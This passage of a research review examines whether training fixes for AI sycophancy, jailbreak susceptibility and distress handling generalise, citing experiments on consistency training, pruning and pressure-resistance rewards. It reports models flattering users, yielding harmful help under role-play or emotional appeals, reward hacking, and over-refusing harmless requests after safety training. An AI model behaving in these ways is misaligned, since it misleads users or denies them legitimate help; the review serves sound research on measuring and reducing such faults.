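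In two of the three areas, the difficult test showed a larger improvement than live traffic did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. As with Anthropic's stress test, that choice tends to overstate the newer model's improvement. Even so, a 65% reduction is large for the people affected, and a developer who looked only at the test would have correctly concluded that the model had improved.

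The live figures are also uncertain, because the relevant conversations are rare. About 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI compares finding these conversations to screening for a rare disease. If one conversation in 10,000 is a real case, a detector that is right 99% of the time will flag about a hundred harmless conversations for each real one. The company therefore warns that small differences in method can change its numbers significantly.

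OpenAI also changed more than the model's training. It had begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so some of the reduction may have come from sending conversations to a different model.

The training and the live measurement covered the same subjects, so the results mainly show that a fix can reach real users on the subject it targets. The automated tests contain hints of wider effects. OpenAI tested nine other categories of forbidden content, such as harassment and help with crime. Between August and October, the model improved on eight of them and got slightly worse on the ninth, extremism. Training on distress may have made the model more careful in general, but the October version could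 also have included other safety training. On a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%, a small change that might also be unrelated to the mental-health work.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update in which the company checked more directly for effects on everyday use. ChatGPT now sometimes receives short notes about warning signs from a user's earlier conversations, and OpenAI trained it to take them into account. In simulated high-risk cases spread over several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others. The company also compared responses in ordinary chats with and without the notes, and found no meaningful user preference. That comparison tested only the notes, so it would not have detected a change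 that the training had made to both sets of responses.

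## The view that fixes spread, but with side effects

On this view, fixes carry over to other prompts, but the model learns something broader than the developer intended. A model trained on the coastline exchanges might become harder to sway in every conversation, even when the user is right. Training a model to refuse disguised harmful requests could also make it refuse harmless ones that look similar, and training it not to flatter could make it cold.

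### Training a model to ignore a cue

Models often behave well until a prompt includes an irrelevant cue. A model might answer a quiz question correctly, but choose a wrong answer if the user says they prefer it. It might refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to train a model to respond as it would if the cue were absent.

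One version of consistency training works on the model's outputs. The researchers record the current model's answer to a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two answer options. They then add a cue, such as a statement that the user likes the wrong option, and fine-tune the model to give its original answer to the longer prompt. Nobody has to write an ideal response, and the examples match the model's current abilities because the model has just produced the answers.

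The other version works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = average of ‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training on all of the text was unstable. The model doesn't train on any responses. In a preliminary trial, the researchers copied activations from the clean prompt into a small model while it processed the prompt with the cue. It then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time instead of 49%.

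For the sycophancy experiments, the researchers trained the models on multiple-choice questions in which the user favored a wrong answer, and tested them on exam questions from a different collection. Before training, Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 68% of the time. Both versions of the training raised this to 80%, and accuracy on questions without a suggestion also rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86%, so it had less room to improve. It reached 89% with output training and 87% with activation training, but its accuracy on questions without a suggestion fell by one to three percentage points.

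These results show little sign of side effects, but the test could not have detected stubbornness. The user's suggestion was always wrong, so a model that had learned never to accept a suggestion would have done very well. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much information.

### Refusing harmless requests

The jailbreak experiments did include a test for side effects. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would refuse if asked plainly. In these experiments, the clean prompts were harmful requests, and the cues were tricks such as role-play or burying the request in a list of harmless ones. The researchers kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They tested the trained models on other harmful requests, using some tricks from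 the training data and some new ones. The test for side effects used two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, XSTest and WildJailbreak.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows. Attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that get the harmful answer.

| Training | Attack success rate, ClearHarm | Attack success rate, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
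|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistency of outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistency of activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Direct preference optimization | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

Output training stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. This over-refusal is easy to understand because every training example paired a suspicious-looking prompt with a refusal, so nothing taught the model that some of these prompts deserve an answer. The model also answered about ten fewer of the 86 XSTest requests, which may partly be chance. The drop on WildJailbreak, about 26 of 105 requests, is too large to be chance.

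The loss of helpfulness varied by model. Output training cut Gemma 3 27B's attack success rate on ClearHarm from 76% to 11%, while its answer rate stayed at 93% on XSTest and fell only from 97% to 89% on WildJailbreak. Even for Gemini, some training settings preserved more helpfulness with a small loss of safety. Training against an automated attacker can also cause over-refusal.

Irpan and colleagues stress that the harmless requests in these tests do not represent what users send. If one message in a thousand resembled the WildJailbreak requests, an extra 25 refusals per hundred such messages would mean one extra mistaken refusal in every 4,000 messages overall. Most people would rarely notice, though a crime novelist might run into the problem every day.

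The researchers also did not try to prevent over-refusal, because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. Developers normally add training examples of harmless requests that look harmful, each with a helpful response. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding these examples would solve the problem, but they did not test this.

### Lessons broader than the training data

The effects of consistency training can also spread in useful ways. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B only on jailbreaks, using the output version. Its sycophancy, measured by how strongly biasing cues swayed its answers, fell by 58%. The model had apparently learned something that applied both to harmful requests and to users who suggested a wrong answer.

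Another of their experiments shows how broadly such training can generalize. A model may start to answer as a famous person if the prompt lists enough individually innocuous facts about that person's life. Given 32 facts, a Gemma model took on the identity of villains 93% of the time and of benign figures such as Einstein 97% of the time. The researchers then trained it on 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler, each paired with the model's normal response, along with 200 ordinary instructions. Afterward it did not take on any of the 44 identities in the test, including Einstein's. Training on facts about Gandhi had the same effect. The model had evidently learned to ignore biographical facts as a cue to its own identity, whoever they described.

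Whether that counts as a side effect depends on the user. Someone who wanted to chat with Einstein might be disappointed, but the model's answers to questions about values stayed good. A different version of the training, which matched another part of the model's internal activity, also eliminated every identity but did clearer damage. When the facts described benign figures, the average grade for the model's answers about values fell from 90 to 60 out of 100.

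All of these methods assume that the model behaves well without the cue. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested what happens when it doesn't, by deliberately giving open models various faults and then applying seven kinds of consistency training. All seven made sycophancy worse more often than they reduced it, with reductions in 12% to 42% of runs. Some of the same methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Because consistency training could reinforce a model's existing faults, Irpan and colleagues trained only on prompts that the model had originally handled safely.

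### When the user is right

Real users are often right, and a model should change its answer when they are. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the ability to do this is closely related to factual sycophancy, which is endorsing a user's false claim that the model would otherwise reject. In their account, models generally revise their answers in light of new information, and factual sycophancy happens when they give the user's word too much weight. If they are right, reducing factual sycophancy risks making a model worse at accepting corrections.

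The first tests examined whether the user has any special influence on a model's answers. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered multiple-choice questions that included a claim in favor of a wrong answer, and the source of the claim varied. The models followed an expert or a textbook more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, also made little difference, though a model that agreed merely to please the user should have agreed less in that case.

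The researchers then added questions that the models had initially got wrong, with claims in favor of the right answer, so that half the claims were helpful. Claude Opus 5 seemed far less sycophantic by this measure, adopting the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a credible source made the same claims, Opus 5 adopted them only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. It was also less willing to change its answer when the change would have been right. A model with good judgment would adopt claims from credible sources much more often than claims from unsupported users, but Opus 5's two rates differed by only six points.

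This comparison is less damning for Opus 5 for two reasons. First, a model that is more confident in its initial answers will resist everyone more, regardless of what its developer did about sycophancy. Second, most of the prompts named a credible source without giving any of its evidence. If a user types that a professor chose option B, the model has no evidence beyond the user's claim that the professor exists.

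The researchers changed how individual models behaved by using system prompts that discouraged sycophancy and, on two open models, steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it runs. These changes reduced deference to users and to credible sources together. The two reductions were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four recent models and 0.90 for the open ones. Differences in confidence between models can't explain these reductions, because they came from changing the behavior of a single model.

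### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the two behaviors depend on the same parts of a model by pruning two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Pruning sets some of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to zero. The researchers looked for weights that supported sycophancy but mattered little for other tasks.

Let ℓ be the loss on a response, which is higher when the model is less likely to give that response. The predicted change in loss from setting a weight w to zero is:

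−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive value means that removing the weight should make the response less likely. The researchers averaged this value over 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user who suggested a wrong answer or doubted a right one. They used a second set of 512 examples, containing neutral questions and general instructions, to identify weights to protect. They then removed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights from the billions that remained. They did no further training, and neither set included a credible source.

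Pruning reduced sycophancy, and most of the improvement carried over to new wordings. With the original wordings on new questions, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57% to 38%. With more natural wordings, such as a user checking homework or wanting a second opinion, it fell from 54% to 36%. Qwen's rate fell by 22 points with both kinds of wording. Pruning also helped when users pushed back after an answer, cutting Llama's rate from 85% to 49% and Qwen's from 38% to 15%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

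Scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and coding mostly stayed close to their original levels, though a few fell by three or four points. The models could also still learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt, so they had not stopped using context.

But they did become less responsive to good corrections. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved the model toward the suggested answer. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7.

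| Claim | Llama, before and after pruning | Qwen, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 to 3.63 (down 35%) | 16.37 to 9.42 (down 42%) |
| Credible source suggests the right answer | 6.14 to 2.86 (down 53%) | 24.86 to 18.72 (down 25%) |

Pruning reduced Llama's willingness to accept warranted corrections more than it reduced its sycophancy. A credible source typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 460 before pruning and by about 17 after. Qwen, by contrast, lost more of its sycophancy than of its willingness to accept good corrections. This suggests a fix can partly separate the two behaviors, though this one was not designed to.

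When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, between 30% and 39% of the 1,000 weights matched those selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of about 70% for Qwen and 85% for Llama, while a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1%. The two behaviors therefore depend partly on the same weights.

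The improvement did not extend to social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image, for instance by validating them or accepting their one-sided account. On one personal-advice test, Llama explicitly validated the user in 88% of its responses before pruning and 90% after. Pruning would presumably not have helped the user who quarreled with a partner much, but it did make the models less willing to accept a correction from a textbook.

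Even the natural wordings were tested on multiple-choice questions that the models had to answer with a single letter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model can write before it answers. A model that can reason first can find its own mistake even after a bare challenge. Chatbots can usually do this reasoning in ordinary conversation, so tests that allow only a letter may be a poor guide to the size of the side effect there.

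### Accurate but cold

A model can also become less sycophantic by ignoring how the user feels. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good reply says that the earth is round and also acknowledges the humiliation. The benchmark grades the correction and the acknowledgment separately. Another model plays the user and sends five messages, adapting them to the assistant's replies. Of the 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy and 110 test whether the assistant acknowledges the user's feelings and circumstances accurately and respects their choices.

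The researchers tested eight models, without training them, under a basic system prompt and under one that told them to put accuracy first. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on the sycophancy scenarios fell from 64% to 7%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 27% to 3%. But all eight models more often failed to show warmth when it was warranted, and the increase was statistically significant in five. Gemini's rate of warmth failures rose from 5.5% to 42%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 1% to 15.5%. About half of the warmth failures under the accuracy prompt were severe, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild.

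The accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral tone, so some of the coldness may just come from the models following that instruction. That can't be the whole explanation, because a different, three-sentence accuracy prompt increased warmth failures in three of the four models tested. A version that explicitly allowed warmth still increased them in two.

The models did not become stubborn, at least by this benchmark's standard. No model, under either prompt, broke the benchmark's rule that the assistant must change its position when the user gives new facts or good reasons. This seems to conflict with the findings of Shapira and colleagues, but their prompts mostly named a source and required a letter as the answer, whereas the users in this benchmark gave reasons and the models could reply at length. The rule may also be easy to follow.

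The failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversation because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when one of the eight models failed only one of them, kept the version it had failed. The comparison between prompts is more informative, since they tested every model on the same scenarios under both prompts.

### Training away the side effects

One reply is that side effects come from one-sided data, so developers should add examples where the model ought to give way. Bai and colleagues' preference model likewise had to be trained on both red-team comparisons and ordinary requests for help.

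Much of the evidence for side effects doesn't test this reply, because it comes from methods other than training. Consistency training is an exception, but Shapira and colleagues used prompts, steering and weight edits, and Pulipaka and colleagues used only system prompts. None of those methods showed the model examples of when to hold its position and when to change it.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, did test it on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization with two kinds of data. In one, the model had to keep a right answer when a user pushed back without giving a reason. In the other, it had to correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note. They trained each model on each kind alone and then on both together, using four sets of questions.

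Training only against pressure could have a large side effect. On a set of fact-checking questions, it made Llama 3.1 8B give in 33 percentage points less often, but it also made the model 54 points less likely to correct a mistake after reading the note. Training on both kinds of data made the model give in 26 points less often and left it about as likely as before to use the note.

Even with mixed training, Ma and colleagues found a trade-off in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and question set. Three of those involved Qwen3 8B, which had little room to improve because it gave in only 17% of the time before training. On math problems, mixed training raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 gave in by 11 points. The side effects of training only against pressure also varied. On questions about obscure facts, this training made Llama 3.1 much more resistant to pressure and also better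 at using evidence.

Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors. This fits the overlap from the pruning experiment and may explain why the behaviors are hard to separate. Separating them may still be possible, and other researchers have tried to do so with rewards that directly contrast a model's response to pressure with its response to evidence.

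The reference notes in this experiment always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note would have scored perfectly on using evidence. Real users also bring mistaken articles and half-remembered advice from doctors, which a model has to judge. For small models and factual questions, the results suggest that balanced data can remove much of the stubbornness, but a developer has to measure both behaviors to know whether it has.

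There is less evidence about coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote another system prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four models. It cut sycophancy by about half or more, and no model had more than two warmth failures in 110 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 25%, though the accuracy prompt had lowered it to 7%. The researchers tuned the new prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. If instructions alone can avoid most of the coldness, training on examples that are both honest and kind probably can too, but these experiments did not include such training.

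## Does resistance to one kind of social pressure reach other kinds?

How far a fix for one kind of social pressure carries over to others depends on whether sycophancy is one general tendency or several separate ones. The experiments described so far give evidence for both. Training Gemma only on jailbreaks also made it less sycophantic, but after the weights behind factual sycophancy were pruned from Llama, it still validated users as often as before.

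Tests of sycophancy fixes often say little about this, because the test prompts closely resemble the training data.

### Tests close to the training data

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind described an early fix for sycophancy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as "this movie is great" expressing positive sentiment. They put each claim into a template in which a professor of linguistics agrees or disagrees with it and asks for the model's view. The professor's opinion was unrelated to whether the claim was true, so the model had to learn to ignore it. The researchers dropped any claim that a model got wrong without the opinion, since a model that doesn't know the answer might only learn to respond at random.

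The researchers then tested the models on other subjects. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no right answer, the models repeated the user's opinion between 4.7% and 10% less often after training. They also showed the models false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, that a user claiming to be a professor of mathematics endorsed. Before training, the models tended to agree with the user. Afterward, the smallest model always agreed and the others almost always disagreed.

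The resistance had spread to new subjects, but the pressure was much the same each time. A user with a short biography stated an opinion, and the model picked an answer from a list. Wei, Huang and colleagues said it was unclear whether the results would hold in other prompt formats. Every sum was false, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would have scored perfectly on them.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) later applied the same method to two Gemma 2 models in *A Few Bad Neurons*, with mixed results. The smaller model's rate of siding with the user fell from 91% to 49% on questions about language research and from 90% to 80% on philosophy, but stayed near 50% on politics. The larger model's rates hardly changed on any of the three subjects.

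Their own method retrained only the roughly 3% of neurons that best predicted sycophancy. In the smaller model, the retraining cut agreement on language research and philosophy from about 90% to 50%, but raised it on politics from 50% to 80%. The larger model also became less sycophantic on the first two subjects and more so on politics. A fix can therefore have opposite effects on different subjects even when the kind of pressure stays the same. But the drops to 50% are hard to interpret, because a model could get that score by guessing.

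In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained models to handle pushback. Their method, Pressure-Tune, uses 11,190 conversations built from multiple-choice science questions. In each one, the assistant answers correctly, the user says the answer is wrong and suggests another, and the assistant explains why its original answer was right. A stronger model, given the correct answers, wrote the explanations.

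The researchers tested eight models on new science questions with the same kind of pushback. They also tried a slightly different situation, in which the user states a wrong belief in the first message.

| Model | Resisted pushback, before and after training | Resisted a belief in the first message, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30% to 85% | 71% to 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% to 55% | 58% to 74% |
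| Llama 3 8B | 1% to 60% | 26% to 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% to 83% | 7% to 63% |

The training carried over from pushback to wrong beliefs stated in the user's first message, but with much less benefit. Across all eight models, resistance to pushback rose by an average of 56 percentage points, while resistance to stated beliefs rose by 15. Llama 3.1 accounts for almost half of the smaller gain, and the other seven models gained an average of 9 points. Some models had less room to improve on the stated-belief test, but Llama 3 had plenty and still gained only 7 points. The user's suggestion was wrong in both tests, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models also became harder to correct.

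A newer training method does not require known correct answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer each question 64 times and predict how people would answer. The model earned more reward for answers that were more common among the 64 than its predictions implied. After this training, the share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. But the test questions came from the same set of 1,000 true-or-false items as the training questions, and the researchers did not measure the effect on open-ended replies.

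### Separating pressure from evidence

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested a fix on a much wider range of situations. They trained models to resist claims of authority, then checked them for several other kinds of sycophancy.

The researchers built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group has one question and two opposing bodies of evidence. For example, one question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The first body of evidence describes a Finnish trial in which recipients reported greater wellbeing and stayed in work. The second gives the projected cost of such programs and an estimate that they reduce the labor supply.

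The researchers first recorded the model's answer to each body of evidence without pressure, and kept the group only if the two answers contradicted each other. They then added pressure at three levels, with the user favoring a basic income as an interested student, an economist, or a Nobel laureate who is absolutely certain. The user always favors a basic income, so the evidence supports that view in half of the prompts and contradicts it in the other half.

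Mohsin and colleagues want a model to have two properties. Let π be the distribution of the model's answers, Q the question, C and C′ the two bodies of evidence, and Pⱼ the pressure at level j, where ∅ means no pressure.

Pressure independence: π(· | Pⱼ, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q)

Evidence responsiveness: π(· | Pⱼ, C, Q) ≠ π(· | Pⱼ, C′, Q)

The training targets two properties. The model should keep its answer under pressure when the evidence stays the same, and change it when given opposite evidence. A model that gave the same answer every time would have only the first property, so training for both guards against the side effect that Ma and colleagues found when they trained only against pressure.

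Pressure independence is a debatable ideal because an economist's opinion about economics is some evidence. But even a Nobel laureate's certainty should count for little when the prompt includes relevant studies.

The models learned by reinforcement learning. They wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favored the ones that scored best within each group of four. A small language model judged whether each answer supported or contradicted the answers recorded without pressure. The score had five parts:

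- Pressure resistance rewards an answer for not contradicting the one the model gave to the same evidence without pressure.
- Context fidelity rewards it for actively supporting that earlier answer.
- Position consistency applies only when the evidence contradicts the user, and rewards the model for taking the side of the evidence.
- Factual correctness applies only to mathematics and physics. It makes the same comparison as context fidelity, so it gives extra weight to the model's own unpressured answer and doesn't use an answer key.
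- The agreement penalty deducts points for hedging and for endorsing the user's opinion. As written, it applies even when the evidence supports the user.

When the researchers left out one part at a time, the behavior that part was meant to control suffered most. This suggests that a developer can adjust these behaviors somewhat separately, though the researchers measured the behaviors in much the same way as they rewarded them.

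Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on answers it had given without pressure. This step alone made the models easier to sway. On opinion questions, Llama 3.1 8B originally kept its position against the Nobel laureate 89% of the time. That rate fell to 74% after fine-tuning, then rose to 95% after reinforcement learning.

### How far the resistance spread

The table lists the tests roughly in order of how much they differ from the training prompts. The second and third rows are for Llama 3.1 8B only.

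| Test | What differs from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of authority on new questions | Only the question | Kept its position 97% of the time instead of 96% on factual questions, and 97% instead of 94% on opinions |
| An expert or a group in the user's story favors one side | The pressure is part of the story | Kept its position about 2 points more often on factual questions and 3 on opinions |
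| The user is emotionally invested in one side | The pressure is emotional | Improved by 2 points on factual questions but not on opinions |
| The user suggests a wrong answer | No evidence and no expert | Gave in 53–64% of the time instead of 69–80% |
| "Are you sure?" | The pressure follows an answer | Gave in 0–4 points less often |
| Feedback on the user's own work | The user wants an evaluation | Bias toward the user's work fell by 2–7 points |
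| Personal advice: validation and indirectness | No claim to check | Fell by 11–18 points |
| Personal advice: framing and moral endorsement | The model must question the user's account | No improvement |

The drop of about 16 points for suggested wrong answers is good evidence of transfer, since the training data had no quiz questions of that kind. But the trained models still gave in more than half the time.

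The small change for "Are you sure?" is less informative because none of the models gave in more than about 6% of the time before training, so they had little room to improve. Llama 3.1 8B never gave in, yet in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues it abandoned 92% of its correct answers when the user named a wrong alternative. Either expressing doubt and suggesting another answer are very different kinds of pressure, or the researchers scored them very differently. In both cases, a good score on one pushback test is weak evidence of a good score on another.

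Training had no clear effect on how often Llama 3.1 8B kept its position on opinion questions under emotional pressure. The rate was 93.4% before training and 93.1% after. With about a hundred opinion prompts split among three kinds of pressure, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the training data, which contained claims of authority but no emotional pressure.

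The last two rows come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark of open-ended advice. It checks whether a model offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance, accepts the user's framing, or endorses conduct that other people consider wrong. Scores on the first two measures improved, but resistance to pressure may not be the reason. The unpressured answers used in training came from a prompt telling the model to state its position in the first sentence, and the reward penalized hedging. A model that learned this blunter style would score better on indirectness even if it was as willing as before to take the user's side.

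There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The drops for suggested wrong answers differ by at most about one percentage point across all five models, which is surprisingly uniform for tests of 200 questions. The paper lists scores for the trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual and opinion questions that are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error. It gives the ELEPHANT results only in its conclusion, without a table or the rates before training.

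### Why a one-sided story is different

Framing and moral endorsement are the most important faults in the message about a quarrel, and we have good reason to think training on authority might not reduce them.

In the training prompts, the pressure is a separate sentence. The researchers could delete the Nobel laureate's opinion, see how the model answered the rest, and train the model to keep giving that answer when the opinion was included. They could not do this with the quarrel, because deleting the details that favor the user would leave almost nothing to answer.

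The quarrel also requires a different skill. When the laureate contradicts the evidence, the prompt already contains a reason to disagree, but the user's account might not. The model has to consider what is missing, such as why the partner canceled, and point out that it has heard only one side.

Training for evidence responsiveness might even discourage a model from questioning the user's account. It rewards the model for following the evidence in the prompt, and in the quarrel, that evidence is the user's account. A model that had learned to trust whatever information it receives would side with the user. Mohsin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they say that better framing and moral judgment would require challenging the user's premises. Adding more training examples that feature professors and laureates probably wouldn't teach a model to do that.

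### One tendency or several?

Ye and colleagues classify sycophancy by whether it is directed at the user's position or at the user as a person, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Changing a correct answer about a coastline is explicit and concerns the user's position. Accepting a one-sided account of a quarrel is implicit, while reassuring the user that their anger is justified concerns the user as a person. Only one of the 70 papers they reviewed covered implicit sycophancy about a person's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback.

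A model's ranking can reverse depending on which category of sycophancy is tested. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals. ELEPHANT ranked it the least sycophantic. The two benchmarks may not have tested the same version of Gemini or compared it with the same models, but a developer who used only one of them could misjudge how sycophantic it is. Similarly, GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, even though OpenAI measured a large reduction in live use.

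These categories describe behavior, so they can't show whether different kinds of sycophancy share a cause. One way to find out is to check whether models that often give in to one kind of pressure also often give in to others. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, tested 16 models that answer questions about medical images. After a model answered correctly, they applied one of seven kinds of pressure and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

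Xu and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of pressures across the models. A correlation of 1 means the two rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The highest was 0.80, between ethical or economic arguments and attempts to make the model doubt itself. Expert correction and emotional appeals had a correlation of 0.74. Authority and social consensus were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Authority and mimicry had a correlation of −0.51, so models that were better at resisting one tended to be worse at resisting the other. Xu and colleagues regard mimicry as surface imitation more than social influence, which may explain why it differs from the other pressures.

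Of the 21 correlations, 17 are positive, and the average of all 21 is about 0.35. This suggests that models differ in their general willingness to give in, but that this explains only part of their behavior. With 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so many of the individual correlations are weak evidence. The researchers also selected questions on which pressure had already changed some model's answer. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that training a model to resist one kind of pressure would help it resist another.

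In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in models' internal activity associated with sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. They found a separate pattern for each and could strengthen or weaken one behavior without affecting the other two. If training also acts on these patterns separately, a model could learn to stop endorsing false claims but still praise users' work too highly.

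In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided agreement into three kinds, motivated by warmth, a desire for approval, or fear of conflict. They used system prompts to elicit these kinds from Gemma 2 in 948 socially awkward situations. The replies were so similar that a classifier identified the kind from the text only 58% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly.

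Some of that separation is unsurprising, because the model was reading different instructions. When the researchers removed the instructions and used only situations to prompt each kind of agreement, they could still tell the three kinds apart with 97% accuracy, though the situations also differed in content. More importantly for transfer, the three kinds shared a large pattern and used mostly the same attention heads, the components that move information between words. Removing the patterns specific to each kind had little effect on the output. A fix that acted on what the three kinds share could therefore reduce all of them.

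### Sycophancy and refusal under pressure

Training in the opposite direction provides further evidence of a shared basis. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, made three Qwen3.5 models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on 1,000 flattering or overly agreeable responses, mixed with 1,000 ordinary instructions. They then tested the models on 296 harmful requests. In one version, each request ended with a short appeal urging the model to comply through praise, trust, dependence or disappointment.

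After the training, the refusal rate for these pressured requests fell by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. Learning to flatter users seems to have made the models easier to talk into giving harmful help.

Another explanation is possible, because harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of situation the researchers designed their sycophancy prompts around. If some of the agreeable training responses complied with such requests, the models would have learned directly from those examples to refuse less, without any transfer from flattery.

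Wang and colleagues also reduced how much sycophancy the models learned by adding an internal pattern associated with sycophancy during fine-tuning and removing it afterward. Because the pattern was already present, training didn't have to change the weights as much to produce it. In the largest model, this lowered the sycophancy rate by 53.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses, and restored about 95% of the lost refusals under pressure. The middle model recovered more than half of its lost refusals, and the smallest refused more often than it had originally.

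But the same approach did not reliably increase refusal of harmful requests that came without an appeal. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points, but refusal of these requests also fell, by 7 points. In the largest model, refusal rose by less than 2 points. Reducing a model's tendency to please seems to help when the user makes pleasing them part of the request, but it doesn't help the model recognize that a request is harmful.

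The gains under pressure are somewhat uncertain because the researchers selected which trained versions to report, and some of the training recipes were exploratory. The gains also came from limiting the damage done by training that had made the models worse, so a developer who starts with an ordinary chatbot and makes it less sycophantic might see a smaller benefit.

### Implications for everyday advice

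Suppose the user who quarreled with a partner mentions that a therapist called him manipulative. Mohsin and colleagues' results suggest that training the model to resist pressure from authority would make it slightly less likely to adopt the therapist's view without good evidence. If the model gives a balanced reply and the user insists it is wrong, training like Pressure-Tune might help the model stand by it. This second inference is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues tested only questions with a correct answer, and the model would first need to give a reply worth defending.

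None of these experiments gives much reason to expect a better reply when the user is simply hurt and tells the story from their own side. Most of the sycophancy Anthropic found in Claude's guidance conversations came without pushback, so a fix that worked only against pushback would leave most of it in place.

Developers who try to make a chatbot more supportive by rewarding agreement in conversations about relationships may also make it easier to manipulate in dangerous conversations. They should therefore test whether it refuses harmful requests both with and without emotional pressure.

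To reduce sycophancy in ordinary advice, developers probably need training examples with implicit pressure, like the one-sided detail in Anthropic's relationship scenarios. They could also write the same quarrel twice, once from each partner's side, and reward the model for giving compatible judgments. The second account would serve as a comparison, like the unpressured prompt in Mohsin and colleagues' experiment, and show how much the model's answer depends on who is telling the story.

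## Does refusal training reach new attacks and everyday requests?

Making a model less eager to please does little to make it refuse plainly stated harmful requests, so developers also train refusal directly, often on jailbreaks that worked against an earlier model. They want the model to resist attacks it wasn't trained on, respond sensibly to plainly worded requests, including those where the same information could help a student or a criminal, and keep answering harmless ones. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model that refuses every request resists every attack but fails to answer harmless questions.

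### Attacks the model has not seen

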